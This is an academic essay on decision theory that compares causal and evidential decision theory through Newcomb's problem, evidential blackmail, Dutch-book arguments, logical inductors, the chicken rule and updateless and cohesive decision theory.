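Chances change over time. Before the predictor acts, the chance that the opaque box will be empty, given that the agent takes both, is close to 1. Just before the agent chooses, the money is already in the box or it isn't, so the chance that the box is empty is the same for both acts. CDT therefore recommends two boxes if it uses the later chances and one box if it uses the earlier ones. Elstein and Williams think agents should use the later chances when deciding, because only an act's effects matter to whether one should do it.

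Elstein and Williams don't discuss blackmail, but the earlier chances can be applied to it. When the researcher has found out whether there is a scandal but hasn't yet forecast the agent's response, the chance of a scandal is already 0 or 1, whatever the agent will do later. If the researcher has some small chance of error, so that the conditional chances are defined, paying comes out $100 million worse than refusing. An agent using the chances at that moment would therefore refuse to pay, and an agent using the chances at the corresponding moment in Newcomb's problem would take one box. One can therefore agree with EDT about the boxes without adopting the strong form, but this requires choosing a moment that Elstein and Williams would reject, and the choice needs some other justification.

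### Egan's middle position

Fusco uses the lemma against a proposal by Andy Egan, who brought several cases against CDT, including the psychopath button. In another, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator. She wants to shoot only if she will hit him. She believes that a brain lesion causes both murderous tendencies and bad aim, but she is fairly confident that she doesn't have it, so under CDT she should shoot. Yet if she does shoot, she probably has the lesion and will probably miss.

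Egan thinks Mary should use the causal beliefs she will have once she has acted. She should consider how likely it is that she would hit if she shot, given that she does shoot. By the collapse lemma, this quantity is Pr(hit | shoot), so the apparent compromise is EDT, even though it keeps the causal counterfactual and adds only the usual rule for learning from evidence. Egan wanted a theory on which agents take both boxes and Mary doesn't shoot. This formula can't provide one, and an agent who followed it would also pay the researcher.

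Fusco shows that the lemma still holds for Lewis's version, which does without Gibbard and Harper's either-or principle. Lewis rejected the principle because, if nobody flips a fair coin, it seems arbitrary to say either that it would have landed heads or that it would have landed tails. He replaced such outcomes with chances, so that flipping the coin would give heads a chance of one half.

A causal theorist can reply that Egan's argument restates the old evidential one and reject it for the same reasons. Fusco prefers to reply that accepting a counterfactual about chances isn't like learning an ordinary fact. For example, someone who accepts that it might rain should give rain a probability above zero, but conditioning cannot raise a probability from zero. If chance counterfactuals also constrain beliefs directly, conditioning may be the wrong way to predict what Mary will later believe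 about them.

Gallow's theory and ratifiability avoid the collapse because the lemma applies only when the act in the counterfactual is the act the agent conditions on. Both depend on what some other act B would have brought about, given that the agent does A.

### Counterfactuals that experience could correct

Abram Demski has argued for the strong form in several later posts. He starts from a principle close to the weak form, that supposing what is already true should change nothing. An agent that fully understands its situation should therefore be right about the consequences of the act it actually performs. For an agent that is still learning, he proposes that its counterfactuals should not be systematically correctable.

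Demski wants a standard for counterfactuals similar to one that logical induction meets for beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about the results of long computations, and refines them over time. The algorithm may be wrong about many things, but no bettor with limited computing power can exploit its errors without limit. Similarly, if an agent performs an act repeatedly and the results keep differing from what it thought the act would bring about, some simple correction would improve its forecasts, and the agent should already have made it.

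He illustrates this with an unfair game of matching pennies. The agent picks heads or tails, and the opponent sees the pick before responding, so the agent always gets 0. The other pick would have won 1 against the opponent's actual response. If the agent's counterfactuals hold that response fixed, it prefers whichever side it least expects itself to pick. Its picks then look random, and it comes to value each side at 1/2 even though it gets 0 every time.

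Suppose the agent can also decline to play, which is worth 1/4. An agent following EDT expects 0 from either pick, so it declines. The agent with the faulty counterfactuals keeps playing because it expects 1/2, but it never gets that return.

This is a good argument against those counterfactuals, but a causal theorist wouldn't normally use them. The opponent responds after seeing the pick, so the pick causes the response, and an ordinary CDT agent also expects 0 and abstains. The example would challenge CDT only if the opponent predicted the pick instead of seeing it.

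### A Dutch book in Death in Damascus

Death in Damascus, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* credits to Gibbard and Harper, has such an opponent. If the journey to Aleppo costs nothing, a CDT agent that settles into indecision assigns each city a 50% probability. It then thinks either choice would give it a 50% chance of escape, although it knows Death is never wrong.

In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski turns this into a sure loss with two bets. The agent can place the first bet as part of its choice, so its options are to stay, to run, to stay and bet, or to run and bet. The bet costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent survives. While choosing, the agent uses its counterfactual expectation to value the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so it accepts.

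After the agent chooses, but before it learns anything else, the bookie offers it 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The agent now knows which city it has chosen and is sure it will die there, so it accepts again.

| | Agent dies | Agent survives |
|---|---|---|
| Bet placed with the choice | −1 | +2 |
| Bet placed after the choice | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent can foresee all this and still place the first bet, because the bookie will offer the second bet whether or not the agent takes the first. An EDT agent would decline the first bet because it expects to die wherever it goes.

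Alex Appel objected that this works for Death in Damascus but not in every case where CDT and EDT disagree. In Appel's example, an agent slightly prefers the left-hand path to the right-hand one and would go right only if a cosmic ray disturbed its circuits. Its counterfactual expectation for going right is −10, but its conditional expectation is −1,010, because being hit by the ray is worth −1,000. To exploit the difference with bets like Demski's, the bookie has to get the agent to go right. But a bet big enough to do that makes going right the sensible choice, so going right is no longer a sign of a cosmic ray.

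Demski answered with much smaller bets, the first made before the agent chooses a path. If there is a one in a million chance that a cosmic ray will make the agent go right, it will pay a millionth of a unit for a promise of 2 units if that happens. When it chooses to go left, it considers the promise worthless and sells it for a tenth of a millionth, for a net loss of nine-tenths of a millionth. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have published a related argument against CDT in *The Philosophical Quarterly*.

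### The revised argument

In 2020 Demski gave a more general version with the bets in this new order. It applies to any act A that the agent might perform, if A's counterfactual expectation C differs from its conditional expectation E. Suppose E is higher. Before the decision, the bookie sells the agent a contract that pays the agent's eventual result minus C if it does A, and nothing otherwise. The agent values this contract at Pr(A) × (E − C), which is above zero, so it will pay something for it.

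During the decision, the bookie offers to buy the contract back for less. If the agent considers doing A, it now expects the result C, so the contract is worth C − C = 0. If it considers doing anything else, the contract pays nothing. Either way, it should sell. If C is higher than E, the bookie reverses the contract and the same argument applies.

The argument applies to an agent that refuses to pay Fallenstein's researcher. Suppose the researcher is infallible, the message has arrived, and a CDT agent is 60% confident that it will pay, so it gives a scandal a 40% chance. In millions of dollars, its counterfactual expectation for paying is −100 − 0.4 × 150 = −160, while its conditional expectation is −100. Before the decision, the agent values a contract that pays the agent's result plus 160 if it pays the researcher at 0.6 × 60 = 36. The bookie can sell it this contract for $20 million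 and buy it back during the decision for $10 million, so the agent loses $10 million even though it then refuses to pay the researcher.

The bookie's opportunity shrinks as the agent becomes surer that it will refuse.

| Agent's confidence that it will pay | Counterfactual expectation of paying | Conditional expectation of paying | Value of the contract beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −$160 million | −$100 million | $36 million |
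| 1% | −$248.5 million | −$100 million | about $1.5 million |
| One in a million | about −$250 million | −$100 million | about $150 |
| Zero | −$250 million | Undefined | Nothing |

### How a causal theorist can answer

The last rows of the table contain one reply. In a traditional Dutch book argument, any sure loss, however small, counts against an agent. If we instead judge agents as Garrabrant and colleagues judge beliefs, small losses are tolerable and only unlimited losses disqualify an agent. An agent may then keep a large gap between its counterfactual and conditional expectations for an act it will almost certainly never perform.

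An agent that knows it follows CDT might also know what it will do, in which case the argument doesn't apply to its other options. Demski replies that real agents are seldom certain of their own choices. He adds that CDT is supposed to advise any agent, including one that may not take the advice. Causal theorists make the same assumption when they use the smoking lesion, since a population of EDT agents would never produce the required correlation.

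But whether the bookie is guaranteed a profit depends on the source of the uncertainty. Suppose the agent performs A only because a random device occasionally overrides its choice. The contract then gets its value from the occasions when the device takes over, and on those occasions the agent doesn't choose whether to sell the contract back, so the bookie has no guaranteed profit. Demski accepts that this agent escapes the sure loss, and makes the weaker complaint that CDT still gives it bad advice.

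Another difficulty is that both arguments need the agent to trade during its decision. A causal theorist may say that CDT is a rule for choosing, not for forming beliefs. On this view, the agent always believes what its evidence supports, including that Death will find it, and uses the counterfactual figures only to rank its options. The agent still trades, because buying or selling is part of an option and CDT must rank it like any other. But the trades are now a sequence of choices that the agent would have liked to arrange differently, rather than a sign that it contradicts itself about the odds. Causal theorists already accept that their agents would sometimes pay to bind themselves in advance.

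They can also dispute the assumption that the contract doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. A contract that pays out if the agent does A could give it a reason to do A, and an agent that foresees this may value the contract differently. Demski points out that the bookie can shrink the stakes, and that Dutch books always assume the bets don't affect what they are about. He concedes that this isn't completely convincing, since different rules might govern probabilities for things the agent controls.

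The arguments therefore show that an agent can lose money to a bookie if its two expectations differ, at least when it is really unsure what it will do. They don't show that making the expectations agree is worth the losses this causes in other problems. In blackmail, for example, the wavering refuser could protect itself from the bookie by adopting the strong form, but it would then pay the researcher $100 million.

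### The law of logical causality

Demski doesn't want agents to adopt the strong form by giving up counterfactuals. He wants a better account of what depends on what. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT Part 1*, he lists four assumptions under which CDT and EDT agree:

- The same diagram correctly represents both the causes and the probabilities in the problem.
- Every act has at least some small probability.
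- The agent knows its own decision, which may be to choose at random with certain probabilities.
- Nothing influences the act except that decision.

If all four conditions hold, an agent that knows its decision can learn from its act only about the act's effects. Its conditional expectations then match its counterfactual ones.

Demski considers the last assumption the shakiest. A perfect predictor foresees even a random choice, so something besides the decision seems to be connected to the act. He answers that we have drawn the causal arrows backwards. If an agent experiments by varying its acts at random, anything that perfectly tracks those acts will vary with them, just as an effect would. Under his resulting rule, the "law of logical causality", an agent must treat an event as causally downstream of its act if conditioning on that event changes the probability the agent gives to the act.

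Under the law, Death's prediction is downstream of the man's choice, so the man stops expecting to escape. A perfect predictor's forecast in Newcomb's problem is also downstream of the agent's choice, so the agent takes one box. If the predictor knows no more about the agent than the agent does, the agent's knowledge of its own decision screens off the forecast. The forecast can then stay upstream, and the agent takes both boxes. The smoking lesion stays upstream for the same reason.

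One commenter objected that two identical programs on separate machines can't each be an effect of the other. Demski replied that he means logical causality, not physical, so each program should think of itself as controlling its copy. This is close to FDT's view of copies. But under FDT an agent considers what depends on its procedure, while under the law it infers dependence from correlation, and these methods give different answers in evidential blackmail.

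Once an infallible researcher's message has arrived, there is a scandal if and only if the agent refuses to pay. An agent that is unsure what it will do would therefore change its probability of paying if it learned whether there was a scandal. The law requires it to treat the scandal as an effect of its answer, even though any scandal happened before the researcher wrote. It then thinks refusing would cause a $150 million loss and paying would prevent it, so it pays for the same reason a CDT agent would pay to stop a real threat.

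Demski found the same behaviour in an agent he had expected to act causally. The agent forecasts results with a logical inductor and judges each act by what happens when it tries that act at random, as in a controlled experiment. A disaster has a 1% chance, and a perfect predictor's letter asks for half of what the disaster would cost. The agent learns to pay because, whenever it receives the letter, the disaster happens if it refuses and doesn't happen if it pays.

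The experiment misleads the agent because the predictor selects the trials. The predictor foresees even the random choices, and sends no letter when the agent would refuse and no disaster has occurred, so those harmless refusals never enter the agent's records. Randomising an act protects an experiment from hidden causes only if nobody uses the random result to decide which cases the experimenter sees.

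Demski later noticed that a version of this agent can refuse to pay after all, though for what he considers a terrible reason. Suppose the agent experiments only by avoiding any act it is almost certain it will perform, and that disasters are much rarer than its experiments. If it paid often, nearly every letter would reach it when it was about to pay. Seeing a letter would therefore make it almost certain that it was going to pay, and its rule would make it refuse for that reason alone.

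### Both agents forecast correctly

The strong form applies only to acts with a probability above zero, so it permits agents that behave in opposite ways. Suppose one agent is certain it will pay on receiving the message and another is certain it will refuse. If the researcher is infallible, the two agents' expectations, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| | Agent certain to pay | Agent certain to refuse |
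|---|---|---|
| Expects from paying | −100 | −250 |
| Expects from refusing | −150 | −150 |
| Actual result | −100 | −150 |

Each agent is right about the act it performs. The payer expects to lose $100 million and does, and the refuser, having received the message, expects to have lost $150 million and has. They disagree only about paying, which the refuser never does. Because the refuser gives paying a probability of zero, it has no ordinary conditional expectation for its counterfactual to match. Experience could never correct its estimate that paying would mean losing $250 million, and no bookie could profit from that estimate.

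Both agents therefore satisfy the strong form, so it doesn't exclude the exploit. Worse, it makes any agent that gives both acts some probability, however small, prefer to pay. Such an agent's conditional expectations are −100 for paying and −150 for refusing, and the axiom requires its counterfactuals to match them. The axiom allows refusing only for an agent already certain that it will refuse, and whether it allows even that depends on how one fixes the agent's beliefs about acts it never performs.

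Demski acknowledges that CDT and EDT can satisfy his condition and still respond differently to the letter. He doesn't count this against the condition, because he thinks blackmail calls for deciding in advance how to respond to such letters. How the agent would respond to a letter affects what happens to it when none arrives, whereas his arguments concern problems in which only the agent's actual acts make a difference. That restriction is principled, but it means the axiom doesn't cover Fallenstein's researcher.

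## Beliefs about actions the agent never takes

Neither experience nor bets can correct an agent's beliefs about an act it never performs, so the agent certain to pay and the agent certain to refuse both keep their beliefs about the option they never take. An axiom about such beliefs might rule out one of these agents but not the other.

EDT needs such an axiom in any case, because its conditional probabilities are undefined for any act the agent is certain it won't perform. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this problem affects every deterministic agent with an accurate enough description of itself, because the description implies that every act but one has probability zero.

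### Five dollars or ten

In the usual example, which involves no predictor, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is certain that it will take the $5. As Jessica Taylor explains in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, the agent then has no proper conditional expectation for taking the $10. If its method of calculating assigns that option a low value anyway, the agent takes the $5, as it was certain it would.

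Bets don't correct the mistake either. Scott Garrabrant shows this for logical inductors in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. A logical inductor works like a market, in which traders bet on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. A trader that starts with most of the money can bet that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. This raises the price of that outcome, so the agent takes the $5. The bet was conditional on taking the $10, so the trader gets the stake back and can make the same bet next time.

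### The chicken rule

One remedy comes from agents that choose by proving theorems about themselves. Vladimir Slepnev described such an agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). UDT (updateless decision theory) is a forerunner of FDT. For each act, the agent tries to prove a statement of the form "if I do this, I get that much utility", then performs the act with the highest proven utility.

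In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. An agent that could prove it won't take the $10 could therefore prove that taking it would yield nothing, or that it would yield a million dollars. Benson-Tilsen (2014) calls this the problem of spurious counterfactuals. Slepnev's agent avoids it by following the "chicken rule". It first looks for a proof that it will not perform some act, and if it finds one, it performs that act immediately.

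The agent never has to carry out this threat if its proof system is sound, meaning the system proves only truths. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, for example, the agent can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000. If it could also prove that taking one box yields $42, it could combine the two results to prove that it doesn't take one box. The chicken rule would then make it take one box, so the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system therefore proves only the correct figure for each act, and the agent takes one box.

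The chicken rule doesn't stop an agent from paying the researcher. Once the message has arrived, an agent that knows the researcher is infallible can prove that it loses $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses. The rule guarantees that these are the only losses it can prove, so it pays. The program that Demski described under Fallenstein's post is an EDT agent with this rule. It can never be certain what it will do, and it also pays.

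### Random exploration

An agent can also give each act a small probability by sometimes acting at random. Garrabrant describes an agent that does this in the $5 and $10 problem. It sometimes takes the $10, learns what the bill is worth, and ends up taking it almost every time.

The same need for exploration arises when an organisation pays forecasters to predict the outcome of each of its options. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a design with a separate market for each option and a rule that uses the forecasts to choose one. The forecasters have a proper incentive to be honest only if the rule gives every option some chance of being chosen. The organisation must then sometimes choose an option that the forecasts rate as worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out.

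Some acts are too dangerous to try even as rare experiments. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downward when near the ground. Rare experiments also give poor estimates of conditional probabilities, because dividing by a small probability magnifies errors. If an agent refuses one time in a thousand, an error of 0.0001 in its probability for "refusal and scandal" becomes an error of 0.1 in its probability for a scandal given refusal.

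Another difficulty is that an act may have different results as an experiment than as a deliberate choice. In the Troll Bridge problem, crossing a bridge is worth 1 and staying put is worth 0.5, but a troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an experiment, leaving it with 0. An agent that crosses only as an experiment sees the bridge blow up every time, so it never learns that a deliberate crossing would be safe. *Musings on Exploration* considers this an unfair test, because a troll could target almost any method of learning by experiment. But exploration was supposed to supply the right beliefs about untaken acts, and it does so only if experiments have the same results as deliberate choices.

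Prediction can produce a similar difference. Garrabrant imagines an agent that gets a small reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one if a predictor expected it to take the $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so neither can foresee when the agent will experiment. When it does, the agent finds that taking the $10 adds to its winnings whatever the prediction was. Even though it follows EDT, it learns from this exploration to take the $10, as a two-boxer would. The predictor learns to expect this, so the agent misses the larger reward.

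### Exploration that shrinks to nothing

Taylor found a way to keep the benefits of exploration without experiments. She noticed that the mistaken belief in the $5 and $10 problem is extremely unstable. If the agent assigns any nonzero probability to taking the $10, its conditional expectations become exactly right.

Her agent consults an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a conditional probability is above or below a given number. The oracle can answer questions about programs that consult it, including the agent. An ordinary oracle of this kind may give any answer when the condition has probability zero, so an agent that always takes the $5 is as consistent with it as one that always takes the $10.

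Taylor requires the oracle to be a limit of oracles that give every possible set of answers a positive probability. Under each of those oracles, the agent has some chance of performing every act, and its beliefs about acts it never takes are the limits of its beliefs under them. She proves that such an oracle always exists and that an agent using it takes the $10. The resulting theory is COEDT, or "conditional oracle EDT". She compares it to trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, which keeps only equilibria that still make sense when every player has a tiny chance of making a mistake.

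Work on conditional probability independently supports defining such beliefs by limits. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the usual ratio can't be the definition of conditional probability, mainly because it gives no answer when the condition has probability zero. Karl Popper instead took conditional probability as basic in his axioms, and Vann McGee showed that beliefs satisfying those axioms correspond to beliefs in which such conditions have an infinitesimal probability. Demski concludes that any reasonable repair of EDT will resemble Taylor's, though he adds that this doesn't settle which limit to take.

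The choice of limit matters even without a predictor. Taylor later found a problem in which one part of an agent can take a payoff of 0 or pass control to a second part, which then chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. The second part may settle on 1/2, because in some sequences of oracles the first part is more likely to slip and take 0 if the second part chooses 1. The probability of that slip shrinks to zero, but it still affects the second part's decision.

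### Blackmailing an agent that pays with probability x

To apply the method to evidential blackmail, suppose that the agent pays with probability x when it receives the message, and that it knows x. The result depends on what the researcher can foresee.

If the researcher foresees the actual random draw, the act still reveals whether there is a scandal. For every x strictly between 0 and 1:

Pr(scandal | message and pay) = 0

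Pr(scandal | message and refuse) = 1

Paying therefore costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, however small x is. These figures also hold in the limit, so EDT recommends paying.

Now suppose the researcher knows x but can't foresee the draw, and makes a separate random draw with the same odds to decide what to predict. The researcher predicts payment with probability x, whatever the agent then does, so:

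Pr(scandal | message and pay) = Pr(scandal | message and refuse) = 0.004(1 − x) / (0.004(1 − x) + 0.996x)

The message is still evidence about the scandal, but the act provides no further evidence. Refusing is better by the full $100 million at every x.

| Chance that the agent pays | Probability of a scandal, given the message | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
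| 50% | 0.4% | $100.6 million | $0.6 million |
| 1% | 28% | $142.7 million | $42.7 million |
| 0.01% | 98% | $246.4 million | $146.4 million |
| Approaching zero | Approaching 100% | Approaching $250 million | Approaching $150 million |

This result holds only if the agent knows x. If the agent is unsure of x, paying is evidence that x is high, and so evidence that the researcher predicted payment and there is no scandal.

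Suppose instead that the researcher foresees only one draw in ten and otherwise makes a separate draw. An agent that almost never pays would then expect to lose about $105 million by paying and $150 million by refusing, so it has reason to pay more often, while an agent that almost always pays has reason to refuse more often. Paying and refusing look equally good when the agent pays about 0.2% of the time, and the researcher then collects about $20,000 per attempt on average. An EDT agent no longer always refuses once the researcher foresees more than about 0.8% of the draws, which is also the threshold at which refusing stops being ratifiable.

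### Learning agents that refuse because they expect to pay

Demski expects the predictor's foresight to matter in the same way for agents that learn by exploring, such as the one he found paying a perfect predictor. He thinks they would refuse to pay a predictor who can forecast their actions only as well as they can themselves, though he doesn't prove this in general.

The exception is his agent that refuses even a perfect predictor, because it avoids any act it is too sure it will perform. This rule, called "p-chicken", is a version of the chicken rule for probabilities. To see how well it protects the agent, suppose the limit on how sure the agent can be is 99% and a disaster occurs in one round out of a million.

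Suppose the agent were ready to pay in 1% of rounds. In a million rounds, about 10,000 letters would reach it when it was about to pay, and about one when it was about to refuse. On seeing a letter, it would be 99.99% sure that it was going to pay. This is over the limit, so it would refuse, which contradicts the supposition. Its confidence falls to the 99% limit only if it is ready to pay in about one round in 10,000. In almost all the remaining rounds, the predictor foresees a refusal and sends nothing.

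The agent thus avoids nearly all the losses, but only because so few letters arrive. If its 99% confidence that it will pay is accurate, as a logical inductor's beliefs should be in the long run, it still pays in response to about 99 of every 100 letters that arrive.

If disasters were as common as the scandal in Fallenstein's story (0.4%), then by the same calculation the agent would be ready to pay in about 28% of rounds.

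The rule does harm in other problems, such as a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see inside both boxes, and the predictor fills the large one only if the agent would take it alone on seeing it full. The agent therefore sees a full box only when it is about to take one box. After enough full boxes, it becomes too sure that it will take only one, and the rule would make it take both. Demski argues that the agent will see a full box only a limited number of times, and empty ones from then on.

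### Requiring beliefs to be limits

The candidate axiom is that an agent's beliefs about an act it never performs must be the limit of the beliefs it would have if it performed the act with smaller and smaller probability. If Pr_x stands for the agent's beliefs when it performs A with probability x, then for an act A of probability zero:

Pr(S | A) = the limit of Pr_x(S | A) as x approaches 0

This gives EDT a definite answer where it had none, and the right answer about the $10. It also prevents the payer and the refuser from both being consistent in evidential blackmail, but which one it excludes depends on whether the researcher can foresee random draws. If so, an agent certain to refuse can no longer believe that paying would mean losing $250 million. The limit is $100 million, so the agent should pay, which is the exploit the axiom was meant to prevent. If not, an agent certain to pay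 must believe that refusing would cost it nothing, so the axiom excludes the payer.

Whether a researcher can foresee a program's random choices might depend on its hardware. A researcher who reads the source code can predict the output of an ordinary random-number generator, because that output is calculated, but not the output of a device that measures radioactive decay. It seems wrong for $100 million to depend on which device the program uses. If the agent pays one time in a million, a researcher who predicts by making a separate random draw with the same odds is still right about 99.9998% of the time. Under EDT, the agent should refuse to pay this researcher but should pay one who is always right, although their predictions almost never differ.

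The axiom also needs a rule about what causes the rare acts. In Appel's example, the agent believes that if it goes right, it has been hit by a cosmic ray. This holds however rare the rays are, so it also holds in the limit. Getting the right answer requires imagining that the rare acts come from a random device unrelated to anything else the agent cares about, which already assumes some account of what depends on what.

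Causal theorists have less need for the axiom because, as Taylor notes, CDT always assigns a value to an act the agent never takes. Demski considers requiring causal counterfactuals to be limits as well, which would bring CDT's answers closer to EDT's, but he admits that this requirement would need a justification.

When the agent has no random device, the draws are imaginary. Even an evidentialist who accepts the axiom cannot apply it without first deciding whether the researcher would have foreseen those draws. That is a question about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which is the kind of question the axiom was supposed to settle.

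## Acting on the plan that was best in advance

The agent has to ask what the researcher would have foreseen only because it chooses after the message arrives. Before then, an agent following EDT, CDT or FDT would prefer to be one that refuses, and an axiom could hold it to that preference. The axiom would require the agent to perform the act assigned by the plan that had the highest expected utility before the observation, where a plan is a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation.

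McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this as a calculation that the agent could finish before observing anything. For each plan f, it works out:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

E ranges over possible histories of the world, M(f, E) is how likely the agent thinks E is if it follows f, and U is utility. If f* is the plan with the highest total, an agent that observes X performs the act f*(X). The agent ranks the plans without using the observation.

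The axiom is stronger than ordinary dynamic consistency, which requires only that an agent's plans and later choices agree. An agent that foresees it will pay, plans accordingly and then pays is dynamically consistent, but it still loses $100 million. When the best plan and the later choice conflict, changing either would make them agree, but the axiom requires the agent to change the choice.

### Four worlds, two at a time

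In evidential blackmail, the message may or may not arrive and there may or may not be a scandal. If the researcher is infallible, each plan makes two of the four combinations impossible.

| | Probability if the plan is to pay | Probability if the plan is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Message and scandal | 0 | 0.4% |
| No message, scandal | 0.4% | 0 |
| Message, no scandal | 99.6% | 0 |
| No message, no scandal | 0 | 99.6% |

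A scandal has a 0.4% chance in both columns, so even an agent that ranks plans by EDT's conditional expectations finds no good news in the plan to pay and refuses. The choice of plan affects only whether the message comes in worlds with a scandal or in worlds without one.

This protection holds at any price and any accuracy above zero. A plan to pay costs money whenever a message arrives and never changes the chance of a scandal, so refusing is the better plan. Under plain EDT, the agent's answer depended on both the price and the researcher's accuracy.

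John also keeps his money, because before the first light his chance of torture is the same whether or not he plans to pay. The axiom also protects Conitzer's Beauty, because it ranks her answers in white and black rooms together.

In Newcomb's problem, the plan of taking one box has a much higher expected value than the plan of taking both, so the agent takes one box. A causal ranking of the plans gives the same result, provided the agent ranks them as of a time before the predictor examined it.

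The axiom also covers an exploit that the dominance principle misses. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a case from Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times, with a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2. A bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win its bet.

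Whether the agent hears that it will win or lose, EDT recommends the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. The agent therefore always bets on the weaker team and expects to lose $7 over the series, whereas always betting on the Yankees would make $7. Each bet is better if its own team wins, so the dominance principle doesn't apply. But before any announcement, betting on the Yankees throughout is clearly the better plan.

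### Updateless and cohesive decision theory

Two theories adopt the axiom as their basic rule. Wei Dai set out the first, updateless decision theory (UDT), in a 2009 post called *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He models the agent as a program S that takes an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs S. For each output S could return on X, the agent works out how the larger program would run, then picks the output whose consequences it likes best.

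The agent never uses its input to update its probabilities for the possible worlds. Dai shows that the theory can still reproduce ordinary learning, using an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each ball is drawn, the agent gives a probability that it will be red, and it wants the best average score over every order in which the balls might come. The best plan is to state the proportion of red balls among those remaining, so the agent says 1/2 for the first ball and 4/9 for the second if the first was red. A Bayesian who updated on each draw would give the same probabilities.

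In Dai's first version of UDT, the agent chooses an output for the input it has received. In a later version, which McAllister's formula describes, the agent chooses a complete plan for every input it might receive. The difference matters when the best response to one observation depends on how the agent would respond to another. UDT also treats the agent's choice as settling the output of every copy of its program, as FDT does.

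Meacham reached a similar rule while criticising a defence of standard decision theory. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had described cases where a series of sensible-looking choices leads to a bad outcome. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. All the pieces together are worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Taking one more piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she takes every piece and ends up with −9.

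They blamed Eve's inability to bind herself to a plan, and not her decision theory. An evidentialist could say the same about blackmail, since an EDT agent able to bind itself before the message would bind itself to refuse. Meacham replies that this only tells the agent that it would do well in some other situation. The excuse would be good if every decision rule failed in the actual one, but some rules don't. His "cohesive decision theory" tells the agent to do what it would have bound itself to do. It ranks each strategy s by:

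CoEU(s) = Σ_w ic(w : s) · iu(w)

Here w ranges over possible worlds, ic gives the agent's initial probabilities on the supposition that it follows s, and iu gives its initial utilities. The supposition may be evidential or causal. The agent doesn't need willpower or a plan made beforehand. When the message arrives, it can work out which strategy was best and follow it.

### Paying after losing a coin toss

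The same disregard for what one has learned can also cost money. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. The agent knows these rules and knows that the coin has landed heads.

Under CDT and EDT, the agent keeps its $100 because it can no longer win anything. Before the toss, however, the plan to pay is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 if the predictor is infallible, and the plan to refuse is worth nothing, so the best-plan axiom requires the agent to pay. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that agents following CDT or EDT would also have agreed to the arrangement if asked beforehand.

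The predictor expects to lose $4,950 on each agent that pays, and nobody choosing in advance would want to be an agent that refuses, so this isn't an exploit like the researcher's. But as with the $100 million, the agent gives up money without improving anything it cares about in the world it now knows it is in.

*Another attempt to explain UDT* defends paying by arguing that the decision affects both the heads world and the tails world, which have equal weight. This argument is convincing if the agent still cares about the tails world. Dai's agent does, because its utility function covers how every possible world runs, including worlds it knows it is not in. A person who cares only about how her own life goes from here may reasonably say that the tails world no longer concerns her.

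### Taking an option known to be worse

The most common objection is that the axiom can require an agent to choose an option when it can see that another is better. In the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, an agent that follows CDT or EDT and sees the million takes both boxes, because that gets it an extra $1,000. But the predictor foresees this, so such agents rarely see the million. The best plan is to take one box, so an agent following the axiom gives up the extra $1,000 even when it can see the money in both boxes.

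Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls such recommendations insane. He is criticizing FDT, but his argument also applies to the axiom. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you are certain that you will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. People who refuse are less likely to receive such threats, but you have already received one, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

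Evidential blackmail doesn't raise this problem for a causal theorist, for whom refusing is better both as a plan and as an act. Paying an ordinary blackmailer does prevent the harm, so in that case paying is the better act even though refusing is the better plan.

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a harsher case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death if you take that box. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right-hand box. If she had expected you to take the left-hand box, she would have left it empty. She erred only once in a trillion trillion cases, and nobody will ever predict you again.

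Before her prediction, the plan to take the left-hand box has a one in 10²⁴ chance of killing you, and the plan to take the right-hand box will almost certainly cost you $100. The first plan is better unless avoiding death is worth more than $10²⁶ to you. If it is worth less, the axiom requires you to take the left-hand box even with the bomb in it.

Defenders of the axiom can say that nearly everyone with this plan saves $100 and never sees a bomb. That is true, but it is little comfort to someone who sees one and knows she is the exception. Meacham answers the general complaint that agents should do what seems reasonable by their current beliefs, not their initial ones. He says that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current beliefs, the complaint assumes that standard decision theory is right. His answer shows that the objection isn't a proof, but it doesn't make taking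 the bomb easier to accept. Schwarz similarly admits that neither side can prove its verdict about the $1 from neutral premises.

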